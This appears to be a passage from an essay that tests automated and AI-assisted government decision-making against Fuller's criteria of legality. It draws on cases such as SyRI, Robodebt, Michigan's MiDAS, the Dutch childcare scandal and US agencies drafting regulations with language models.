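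A government could standardise on one model, so that people would no longer get different results from different models. But software companies replace their models every few months. In the car accident case, OpenAI's GPT-4o usually followed the Wyoming rule, while its later model, GPT-4.1, never did. A court that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would immediately have begun deciding most such cases differently, with no change in the statute and no announcement. Keeping the old version would prevent this, but the government would then forgo later models that make fewer mistakes.

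An agency can test how consistently a model decides a claim before acting on the answer, and no reform of the courts could make that possible with a judge. A judge cannot decide the same asylum claim 25 times without remembering it, so inconsistency in human decisions mostly goes unnoticed until somebody compiles statistics years later. An agency can run the claim through a model 25 times, reword it, try a second model, and send it to a person if the answers differ, all before the claimant hears anything. These checks would catch much of the instability that Choi and others describe. They would not have caught GPT-4.1's error in Wyoming, where the model gave the same wrong answer on every run.

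## Can machine-made and machine-applied rules be general, public, clear and stable?

Running a claim through a model 25 times shows an agency whether the answers agree, but not whether the claimant could have known the rule behind them or whether the same rule will apply next month. Even if King Rex had applied his secret code with perfect consistency, his subjects could not have known what it required. Fuller's first seven criteria concern the rules themselves, which machines can affect by applying rules that people have written and by writing new ones.

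### Generality and the microdirective

Writing a rule in code almost guarantees that it is general. A program that pays $200 a week to everyone over 66 with savings below $10,000 cannot favour the minister's cousin unless a programmer writes an exception for him. Anyone who reads the code can find that exception, whereas a clerk who favours him may leave no trace. An agency can also give a language model the same instructions for all claimants, although an official could quietly add a line telling it to be strict with a particular district.

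Statistical systems can divide people into ever smaller classes. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), by the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, imagines where this might end. Lawmakers have traditionally had to choose between a rule, such as "drive no faster than 60", and a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care". The rule is clear, but 60 is too slow for an empty road at noon and too fast for the same road in fog. The standard fits every situation, but a driver may not learn what it required until a court rules on her crash.

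Casey and Niblett predicted that technology would end the need to choose between rules and standards. The legislature would state an objective, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for every situation, which they called microdirectives. Each person would receive the command that fitted her circumstances when she needed it. On a wet evening, one driver's dashboard might show a legal limit of 47 miles an hour, while the driver behind, whose car has better tyres, might see 52.

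"47, for you, now" may not be a law. It resembles the price the mayor names to each market trader. A defender can answer that the formula is the same for everyone, so any driver with those tyres on that road in that rain would also get 47. Ordinary law produces personal commands too. An income tax bill goes to one person and may match nobody else's, yet few people would say tax law lacks generality, because the taxpayer or her accountant can work out the bill from published rates before she earns the money.

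The tax example suggests that a microdirective applies a general law if the person who receives it could have derived it from rules available beforehand. If she can learn it only from the dashboard, she is taking orders, however sensible they are. Fuller drew a similar line in a reply to his critics that he added to *The Morality of Law* in 1969. He argued that a subordinate carries out a manager's directions to serve the manager's purposes, while a citizen follows the law in the course of conducting her own affairs. A driver who receives a new speed limit every few seconds, chosen to minimise the region's total delay and injury, is closer to the subordinate. This may not matter much for speed limits, since people already obey traffic lights, but it would matter a good deal if the commands covered whom a firm could hire that afternoon.

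Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University, argues in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that rules which AI agents adapt in real time would lack generality and publicity, and would amount to arbitrary power rather than law. This is too strong if the legislature has fixed and published the formula and only the inputs, such as the weather, change. It seems right if the formula itself keeps changing, because people then have no general rule to consult.

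So coded-rule systems and language models with uniform instructions can do at least as well on generality as a human office. Statistical systems are general in form, since one formula covers everybody, but this has little value once the formula puts each person in a class of her own and she cannot work out her own result.

### Publicity and the Dutch fraud system

The best-known legal test of secret scoring took place in the Netherlands. Legislation from 2014 let public bodies pool their records in SyRI, short for "system risk indication" in Dutch. The system could link data such as tax, benefits, housing, education and debt records, and flag people whose records suggested fraud. The government did not disclose the risk indicators or the model, and nobody had to tell people they had been flagged.

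A coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued, and in February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque and too hard to check for the law to strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy. The state denied that SyRI used self-learning methods, but the court could not verify this without seeing the model. The court noted that authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", where it might have reproduced a bias against poorer people or immigrants without anyone being able to tell.

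The state defended the secrecy by arguing that fraudsters would adjust their behaviour if they knew the indicators. That argument deserves some weight. Police forces do not publish their patrol routes, and tax authorities do not announce which returns they will audit. SyRI only suggested whom to investigate. Fuller's publicity criterion covers the rules people have to follow, and the Dutch public could read those.

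But this defence works only while a flag leads to a real investigation. If the agency stops a payment whenever the score passes a threshold, the score has become part of the rule about who gets paid, and an agency that keeps it secret is doing what Rex did with his code. The court saw a problem even without automatic stops, because it thought a flag alone could significantly affect a person's private life. An outside inspector with full access to the model could have met much of the court's concern without helping fraudsters. Inspection would protect people against a biased system, but it wouldn't tell them what the rule is.

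A government can easily publish the code of a coded-rule system if it wants to. In 2016 the French tax authority released the source code of its income tax calculator. Few taxpayers can read code, but few can read tax statutes either. Fuller thought laws worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred looked them up, because others follow the example of people who know the law. Publishing the code would also reveal choices that are now easy to miss, such as the programmer's test for "lives alone".

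Publication helps less with the other kinds of system. Some scoring tools use a short list of weights, from which an applicant could learn which facts count against her. She could not learn this from the billions of numbers inside a language model. An agency can publish the instructions it gives the model, but nobody can deduce from them how it will treat a lodger who stays three nights a week. The agency could instead let the public question a copy of the model. The claimant could then describe her lodger before he moves in and see how the model treats her case, which she could not do with a benefits office's manual.

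This is a modest but real version of the promise of Judge.AI, and one of the best arguments for machine administration. It depends on the agency standing by the answer. A citizen who relies on wrong advice, such as New York's chatbot gave, is worse off than one who got none. If the same model answers the question and decides the claim, and the agency honours the answer, the rules become more public for everyone who cannot afford a lawyer. Without that commitment, statistical systems and language models make the rules less public than a published manual does.

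### The retrained permit score

Suppose a city grants late-night permits to cafés. Under its published rule, an applicant passes if her risk of breaking the noise limits is below 20%, and a statistical system estimates that risk from the records of similar businesses. Ana applies for her café, which is new and on a residential street. On 1 March, the records cover 200 cafés of this type, and 36 of them, or 18%, have broken the limits, so Ana would pass. During March, inspectors visit 25 more and find breaches at 10. When the city retrains the system at the end of the month, the records show breaches at 46 of 225 cafés, or 20.4%, so on 1 April Ana fails.

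Ana's plans, the ordinance and the threshold are all unchanged, but she has lost her permit because of how ten other cafés behaved. Someone could at least trace the cause in this example, but a real system might combine hundreds of features, and neither Ana nor the clerk would know why the answer had changed.

The city could say that its rule has been stable all along: applicants pass if the best current evidence puts their risk below 20%. If it ignored the March inspections, it would be using an estimate it knew to be out of date. Many laws depend on numbers that change, such as those that raise pensions with inflation. But an inflation index is a single published figure that anyone can follow, whereas Ana could not see the estimate approaching 20%. If she signed a five-year lease on 15 March, she relied on a score that the city had replaced by the time it decided her case.

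Refusing Ana a permit from April onwards is not strictly retroactive, since it does not punish anything she did in March. Retroactivity is a greater problem when an agency uses its newest model to judge old conduct, for example by reopening last year's benefit claims because the retrained model now flags them as suspicious. Rechecking a million closed files by hand would take so many staff that few agencies would try it, but software can do it overnight. Automation therefore removes a practical protection against retroactive decisions, one that legislatures may never have thought to put into law.

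Most of this is easy to prevent. The city could judge each applicant by the version in use when she applied, announce each retraining a month ahead, and let applicants try the new version before it takes effect. Its decisions would be slightly less accurate. In the example, the city would grant permits for a few more weeks to cafés with an estimated risk of 20.4% rather than 18%. A city that retrains without notice is putting a small gain in accuracy ahead of its residents' ability to plan.

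Language models need the same protection. As the Wyoming results showed, replacing one model with another can reverse most decisions of a certain type. An agency that runs its own copy of a model can keep it for years, but one that rents access can use it only until the company retires it. Coded rules change only when someone edits them, whereas an office custom can shift when a supervisor retires. A good record of the edits also shows exactly what changed and when. But one programmer can change the rule for a whole country in an afternoon. On both prospectivity and stability, coded rules can do better than officials, while statistical systems and language models tend to do worse unless the agency keeps using the same version.

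### Drafters faster and cleverer than people

So far, people have written the rules or at least chosen the system that applies them. Kolt sees three further dangers in AI agents that outperform humans at most cognitive tasks and also produce law. Such agents could issue new rules so quickly that people would not know what the law was. They could reason in ways that people cannot follow, so that nobody could draw a clear standard from their judicial opinions. They could also demand more care than any human can provide, for instance by requiring people to watch for an unfathomable number of risks. Kolt relates these dangers to Fuller's criteria of stability, clarity and the possibility of compliance, respectively. A footnote adds that AI agents might instead make laws more consistent, which could strengthen the rule of law.

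The danger of speed depends on how quickly rules take effect, not on how quickly they are drafted. US federal agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation, take public comments, and then wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it applies. Drafting a rule in seconds does not shorten that wait. But these delays apply to each rule separately. An agency could publish 500 final rules on the same morning and meet the requirement by giving each its full 30 days, even though no shopkeeper could read them all in that time.

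One remedy is to limit the volume. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes that agencies should use language models only as fast as their staff can properly review the output. Another is to equip people with software of their own. The shopkeeper's could read the 500 rules and show her the three that concern her. Similarly, the National Academy of Public Administration says machine-readable regulations could help people find the parts of a proposed rule that interest them. People have always learned most of their law through advisers, so relying on software need not make the law less public, but those without good software would be as disadvantaged as people without a lawyer are now.

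The clarity of machine-made law depends partly on whether the machine's reasoning is part of that law. "Shops must close by ten" is a clear rule even if nobody can understand why the drafter chose ten. In a common-law system, however, lawyers use the reasons in a judgment to work out how far the decision extends. If they cannot follow the reasons, they know who won but not what the rule is. Kolt's objection is therefore stronger against AI courts than against AI legislatures, and a government could answer part of it by giving legal force only to text that people can understand.

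Putting existing law into code tends to make it clearer, because a program cannot run on a vague instruction, but it can also narrow it. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, gives the example of Belgian migration law, which allows some people to apply for a residence permit only if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. The legislature used a broad term so that officials could respond to situations it had not foreseen. Software would need a definition of "exceptional" in advance, or at least data to stand in for one. If the authority published the definition, an applicant could find out where she stood, but the authority would have written a narrower law than the legislature did. Fuller did not think that clarity required such narrowing, and he had no objection in principle to terms such as "good faith".

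A language model can apply a vague term that nobody has defined, which carries risks. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that they asked for answers of fewer than 120 characters. An answer of that length can hardly explain what the category covers or why a grant belongs to it. Coded rules are clearer than most human drafting, and language models are as clear as their users require them to be. A statistical system can return a clear result, but it often gives the person affected no information she could use to change it.

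The case for machines is strongest on consistency between rules. No one can keep every provision of a national statute book in mind, and many contradictions appear only in particular situations. Suppose one regulation requires clinics to keep treatment records for ten years and another requires them to delete personal data after seven. Each is sensible alone, but in the eighth year a clinic cannot obey both. A language model could compare the two provisions, along with millions of other pairs, before anyone had to break one of them. In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney used a tool built by Stanford researchers to search the municipal code for outdated reporting requirements, and proposed repeals to the city's legislators.

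The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, has recommended ways to use AI to find regulations that are redundant, overlap with others or contain wrong cross-references. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry reports this advice but rejects it on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen, because AI tools invent facts and handle law poorly.

Ascher has a better test for deciding which uses to accept. He argues that agencies should not rely on a model's output if checking it takes as much work as doing the job without the model. A claim that two provisions contradict each other easily passes this test, since a lawyer can check it by comparing them. A model's assurance that the whole code contains no contradictions fails, because checking it would mean searching the whole code. False alarms about contradictions waste some time but harm nobody,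 provided a person decides what to repeal.

Coded-rule systems also reveal conflicts, because a programmer who has to make the keep-for-ten and delete-after-seven rules run together must notice that they conflict. But she may let whichever rule runs last prevail and tell no one. Statistical systems do little to reveal conflicts, since they do not represent rules as rules. Kolt also warns that a few companies' models might draft most legal texts. Statutes and judgments drafted with the same base model could agree with each other and share the same mistakes.

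Superhuman drafters seem to endanger the possibility of compliance more than any other criterion. A food safety code might require every restaurant to recalculate the risk from 4,000 combinations of ingredient, temperature and storage time each hour. A cook could do this only with the right software, so some restaurants could comply and others could not. Company tax is already somewhat like this, since few firms manage it without an accountant. But here the state would have created the need for the software, and if it did not also provide it, the code would in effect ban restaurants that could not pay for it.

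Systems that are far from superhuman can already impose unreasonable requirements. Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks after 2006. Smuha, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's work, describes software rules that treated any mistake in the application process as a refusal to cooperate. People could lose benefits for missing a phone call from a caseworker, who might otherwise have called back.

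But a government can use similar software to find such problems before a rule takes effect. An office that plans to require proof of a fixed address could test the draft rule on the records of 10,000 past applicants and count how many could not have provided it. Economists routinely test tax proposals this way to see who would pay more. A statistical system could estimate who is likely to miss a deadline, and a language model could be used to simulate how a tenant with poor English would understand a draft. Whether machines help or harm on this criterion therefore depends largely on whether drafters check who will be unable to comply, and on how they act on what they find.

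### What governments have issued and announced

At least one machine-drafted law is in force. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. A councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had asked ChatGPT to write it and told his colleagues only after the vote. The ordinance seems unobjectionable by Fuller's criteria, since it was a short, published rule that applied to all residents. The councillors did not know that ChatGPT had written it, but they could read the text before voting.

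In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a new office that would use AI to help write laws and review existing ones. Officials expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In 2026, Kolt still described AI drafting there as a plan.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini, citing internal records and interviews with six staff members. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to take each rule from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues "We're flooding the zone" and "We want good enough," and said that the department did not need even a very good rule.

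At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 of the department's staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked for a topic and entered some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people have to obey. By January the department had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule but had not published it.

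In an earlier test, *AI-Generated Regulations* (Raso, 2025) compared a final rule drafted by an AI model with the one the department had issued. The model's version was cursory, and its recommendations depended too much on how many commenters supported a position and too little on their evidence, which is a serious fault in a process where comments are not votes. The model was more promising at summarising comments. Raso expected later models to improve, so the test is weak evidence about Gemini in 2026.

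Other American projects aim at repeal. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents about SweetREX, a tool offered to the housing department in 2025. The tool would read every housing regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the results and staff would decide, but under their instructions elimination was "the default case" and anyone who disagreed had to explain why in writing. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), the officials also planned to have the software write new federal statutes. The released documents do not show whether the department has written or rescinded any rule on SweetREX's advice. Rescinding rules on the planned scale would harm stability as much as adding a great many new ones, because people also plan around the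 rules that a government repeals.

Agencies already use AI for more routine parts of rulemaking. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule. According to Ascher, the Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel in July 2026 that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort them by hand, and that software now does this job quickly and rather effectively.

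On the same panel, reported by Government Executive, the dispute went beyond sorting. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights feared that officials could tell a model to discard every comment that mentioned race or gender. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, thought heavy use of AI might backfire on an administration that wants fewer rules. Courts ask whether an agency connected its evidence rationally to its decision, and an agency may be unable to show this if nobody knows how the system reached its result. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, argues that existing law already requires agencies to explain and justify their reliance on AI, as it does for mathematical models.

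Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, says that American agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it for any specific rule, and that readers cannot reliably detect it. Her abstract is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). People outside the agencies therefore cannot tell how many regulations AI has helped to write, and someone who wants to challenge a rule on this ground does not know which one to challenge. Student Defense (2025) has sued the Education Department over its alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments, and Democracy Forward has sued four other agencies for records about AI and deregulation.

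Dooling concedes that the public has never known which employees wrote a given regulation, or whether an industry lobbyist supplied the wording. Fuller's publicity criterion does not require naming the author, since people can obey a published rule without knowing who wrote it. Secrecy about authorship matters more for the preamble, the long explanation that accompanies an American regulation and that courts and lawyers consult when the text is unclear. At the Transportation Department's demonstration, the presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". If officials decide first and have a model write plausible reasons afterwards, readers who use those reasons to interpret the rule will misunderstand its purpose.

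Public Citizen wants agencies to disclose when, how and with which system they use AI in rulemaking. A sentence in each rule's preamble would provide most of this information with little effort, and would give Dooling's litigants what they lack. Disclosure would not ensure that the reasons an agency states are its real ones. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. Officials could already write insincere preambles without AI, but doing so took months, and the people drafting them sometimes noticed that the rule was a bad idea.

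## Have automated agencies acted as the law says?

Public agencies have used software to pay claims and raise debts for decades, so their record can be checked against Fuller's criterion of congruence. The best documented failure took place in Australia.

### A year's pay divided by 26

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a largely automated scheme to recover welfare overpayments, which became known as Robodebt. By law, working-age benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so that people got help in the fortnights when they earned little. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight. Employers also told the tax office how much they had paid each person, but that figure often covered a whole financial year.

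The scheme's software compared the two figures and sent letters to people whose records did not match, who then had to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or confirmed that the employer's total was right, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings. Whenever this made a past payment look too large, the system raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The department collected the money by docking benefits, seizing tax refunds or using debt collectors.

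Suppose Tess is unemployed for 13 fortnights on a benefit of $500, then finds a job that pays $2,000 in each of the next 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $300 in a fortnight, so it stops altogether at $1,300. Tess reports everything correctly. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight. Someone who really earned that much would be entitled to:

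$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $300) = $150

| | Actual earnings | Benefit due and paid | Averaged earnings | Benefit due on the average | Apparent overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first 13 fortnights | $0 | $500 | $1,000 | $150 | $350 |
| Each of the last 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $150 | None |

The system calculates an overpayment of $350 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights and demands $4,550, or $5,005 with the penalty, though Tess owes nothing. If her earnings really had been $1,000 throughout, she could also have claimed $150 in each of the last 13 fortnights, but the scheme checked for overpayments and gave no credit for that.

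Averaging sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose Tess's neighbour earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, declared none of it and collected the full $500 each time. He was overpaid by $350 a fortnight. His annual total is also $26,000, so the tax record can't be used to tell him and Tess apart. Averaging is also harmless for someone whose pay alternates between $400 and $800, because the benefit falls at a steady rate across that range and the errors cancel out. It fails for people who move in and out of work, as many people on unemployment benefits do. *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, in ANU Reporter, describes an expert report by the social security researcher Peter Whiteford, who says that this had been known for a long time.

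### The warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the statute, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers received a memo stating that the plan would need new legislation. The submission to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. This account comes from the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

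Officials had used data-matching for years before Robodebt. They reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year that showed the strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer when it had paid her. Robodebt removed most of that work. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404.

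In its letters, the department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told claimants to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most debts would be raised against people who did not respond.

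People who appealed often won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in more than 420 cases, the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions was not satisfied with debts because they rested on averaging. Tribunal members disagreed about the method and accepted it in another 114 cases, but roughly four in five of these decisions went against the department. The department corrected the individual cases but kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level of review, so other claimants could not easily learn of them. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful. Officials did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

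According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Deanna Amato learned of her debt of A$2,754 when the government seized her tax refund, because it had sent its letters to her old address. After she sued, the department recalculated the debt as A$1.48, according to a news report kept by the AI Incident Database. The government conceded the case in November 2019. The Federal Court said in its order, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*, that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned her income evenly across the year. The penalty and the seizure were also unlawful.

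According to the judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some had been overpaid, and a few owed more than the department had recovered, but the department could not prove this by averaging. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

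In 2020 the government agreed to refund what it had collected through averaging and to cancel the rest. A first class action settlement, approved in 2021, added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents about what officials had known, and the claimants, who number about 125,000 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), reopened the case. Under the new settlement, which Justice Beach approved in June 2026, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The company that funded part of the litigation has appealed over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but the two settlements alone will cost up to about A$660 million.

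The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. The other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government and concluded in 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the plan to Cabinet. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

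Robodebt was a coded-rule system, and its central averaging step was simple division. A defender of machine administration can fairly say that people broke the law, by giving the software an unlawful instruction and protecting it for years. But the same people could not have done so much damage with clerks. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, reaching 433,000 people would have taken more than two decades, and each review would have included a conversation in which someone like Tess could have said she had been out of work until January.

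### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a related mistake about fraud, which the state's statute defined as an intentional act. In 2013, the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), at a cost of $46 million, and laid off staff. According to Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, the system's programmers set it to treat any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and to find against the person by default. Its findings were based on a mismatch and often an unanswered questionnaire, without evidence of intent. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using.

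The penalty was 400% of the sum in question, on top of repayment and interest, so a claimant accused of obtaining $2,000 by fraud owed $10,000 before interest. The state seized tax refunds and garnished wages. About 1,100 of the accused filed for bankruptcy.

Ng gives the system's error rate as 93%. This figure comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement. A fuller review in 2017 allows a comparison with staff:

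| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These are error rates among accusations, so they do not show how often MiDAS handled ordinary claims correctly. The comparison is also imperfect because staff may have seen different kinds of cases. Findings that staff had worked on were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones, but almost half of them were still wrong, which is a terrible rate for accusations of fraud. Staff may do little to protect a person whose file a computer has already marked as suspicious.

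In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to stop making findings without human review and to refund some of the people it had wrongly penalised. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims to sue state agencies for damages for violating their constitutional rights. The class action settled for $20 million the following year.

### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch childcare scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The worst of the harm came from how officials and judges read a statute, although the scandal also involved an algorithm and is often listed with Robodebt as an algorithmic disaster.

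Dutch parents received a childcare allowance in advance and later had to show what they had spent. From 2013, the tax authority used a statistical system to score applications for the risk of error, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Officials also chose whom to investigate without the system, for example by investigating every customer of a childcare agency they suspected of fraud.

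Once an investigation began, officials applied an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance is €9,000, and the parents can prove that they paid €11,400, or 95% of the cost. A proportionate reading of the law would entitle them to 95% of the allowance, leaving €450 to repay. The tax authority would instead demand the whole €9,000. Officials often also refused such families a payment plan, on the ground that the parents had acted with intent or gross negligence.

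The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and held that the statute allowed a proportionate calculation. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, some of whom lost their homes or their jobs.

The risk model was itself unlawful and unfair, much like the secrecy of SyRI. But families picked by lottery would still have faced the demand for €9,000. Human officials can evidently turn one harsh reading of a statute into thousands of identical wrongs without a machine, if they all follow the same manual and the courts support it. A perfectly faithful AI judge would not have helped much either, because before October 2019 it would have followed the highest court's decisions and ruled against the parents every time.

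### When the law changes and the software does not

The rules in the cases so far were wrong or harsh from the start, but software can also become unlawful when the law changes and nobody updates it. In Australia, people on unemployment benefits must attend appointments and apply for jobs, and a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework penalises those who repeatedly fail to do so. Until 2022, the statute said that officials "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion, which required them to consider the person's circumstances first.

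The software continued to cancel payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people unlawfully lost their income support as a result. The employment department had developed the new law, but its policy staff had not consulted enough with the people who ran the system. Quality checks at two agencies missed the error. After staff discovered it, the department took a long time to pause the cancellations, and the software cancelled payments to 45 more people after the pause.

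Human clerks can also miss a change in the law, especially if nobody updates the manual, but some of them would probably have heard about it, and a claimant's lawyer could have shown the new section to the clerk handling her case. Here the old word "must" was built into a system that Deloitte, in an independent review cited in IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, called "increasingly unstable". In December 2025, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* announced that the department would put human decision-makers back into the process and compensate people harmed by unlawful cancellations. Reductions and cancellations would remain on hold until the department could show that the process was lawful.

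In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records seemed to show that they had left the country for good. The records were incomplete, so a family that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin could appear never to have returned. During a pilot, HMRC had also checked payroll records for signs that the parents were still working in Britain, but it dropped that check when it expanded the scheme. Thousands of parents who had never moved abroad had to prove that they lived in the United Kingdom. HMRC apologised and restored the payroll check.

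### Systems that pay people correctly

The most successful automated agencies get little attention. Between 2015 and 2022, the US Social Security Administration paid almost $8.6 trillion in benefits. Its inspector general estimated that 0.84% of this was paid improperly, mostly as overpayments. Most of the money goes to retirement pensions, which computers calculate from lifetime earnings records and pay every month. The agency does much worse with Supplemental Security Income, its programme for poor people who are elderly or disabled, where roughly one dollar in ten has been paid improperly in recent years. Those payments depend on monthly income, savings and living arrangements, and the agency often learns of changes late.

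Denmark offers stronger evidence about tax, because researchers there worked with the authorities on random audits of thousands of taxpayers. Employers and banks report most income directly to the Danish tax authority, whose computers use it to fill in people's returns. The economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported in 2011 that people evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that others had reported for them, compared with around 40% of the income they had to report themselves. The result shows that an automated assessment based on good records can come very close to what the statute requires. It does not show that the software is more accurate than tax officials, because the audits measured evasion by taxpayers. The US tax authority has long said that arithmetic and copying errors affect fewer than 1% of electronic returns and about 20% of paper ones.

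Automation can also improve congruence by paying people who would not have applied. When a statute entitles someone to money and she never claims it, the published rule has not been carried out, just as if an official had refused to pay her. About a third of the British pensioners entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for those on low incomes, do not receive it. In Norway, most mothers receive child benefit without applying, because the birth register already contains the facts the benefits agency needs. Estonia uses its registers to offer family benefits to new parents, who only have to confirm the details.

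In most of these successes, the agency already has a record of the fact on which the law depends, such as a birth. An annual payroll figure does not show what someone earned in the second week of March, and a departure record does not show where a family lives now. Australia has since closed the gap in its earnings data. Employers now report wages each time they pay staff, and since December 2020 the benefits agency has used those reports to fill in claimants' income statements. With such data, an automated check could have identified Tess's neighbour without pursuing Tess.

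Automated decisions can go wrong even with accurate data if the data doesn't fit the rule. Britain's Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, uses monthly payroll reports. Danielle Johnson, a single mother, was normally paid on the last working day of the month, but when the month ended on a weekend her wages arrived early. The system then counted two months' pay in one monthly assessment and none in the next. Every payment it recorded was real, but her benefit changed as if her salary had doubled and then disappeared. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government had acted irrationally by not providing for such cases, despite ministers' objection that exceptions would complicate an automated system.

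### What the scandals leave out

A fair comparison also needs the error rates of officials. In the US food stamp programme, where state caseworkers decide who is eligible with help from computers, errors amounted to about 11% of the value of payments in the 2024 fiscal year. Applicants' mistakes caused some of these errors. In Britain, where human assessors and officials administer the main disability benefit, people who appeal to a tribunal win about two-thirds of the time. Those who appeal are the people most likely to have a good case, so this figure is not comparable with the one for MiDAS. The tribunal overturns about one in twenty of all initial decisions.

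Errors by automated systems can attract more attention than errors by officials, even when the number of wrong decisions is the same. Imagine ten countries that each have a new benefit rule and 100,000 claimants. In each country, 100 officials decide 1,000 cases each, and each official has a 10% chance of misreading the rule. On average, ten officials per country misread it and decide 10,000 cases wrongly, which makes 100,000 across the ten countries. Suppose instead that each country uses software whose designers have a 10% chance of misreading the rule. On average, nine countries decide every case correctly and one decides all 100,000 wrongly. The total is the same, but only the country whose designers misread the rule is likely to hold a royal commission.

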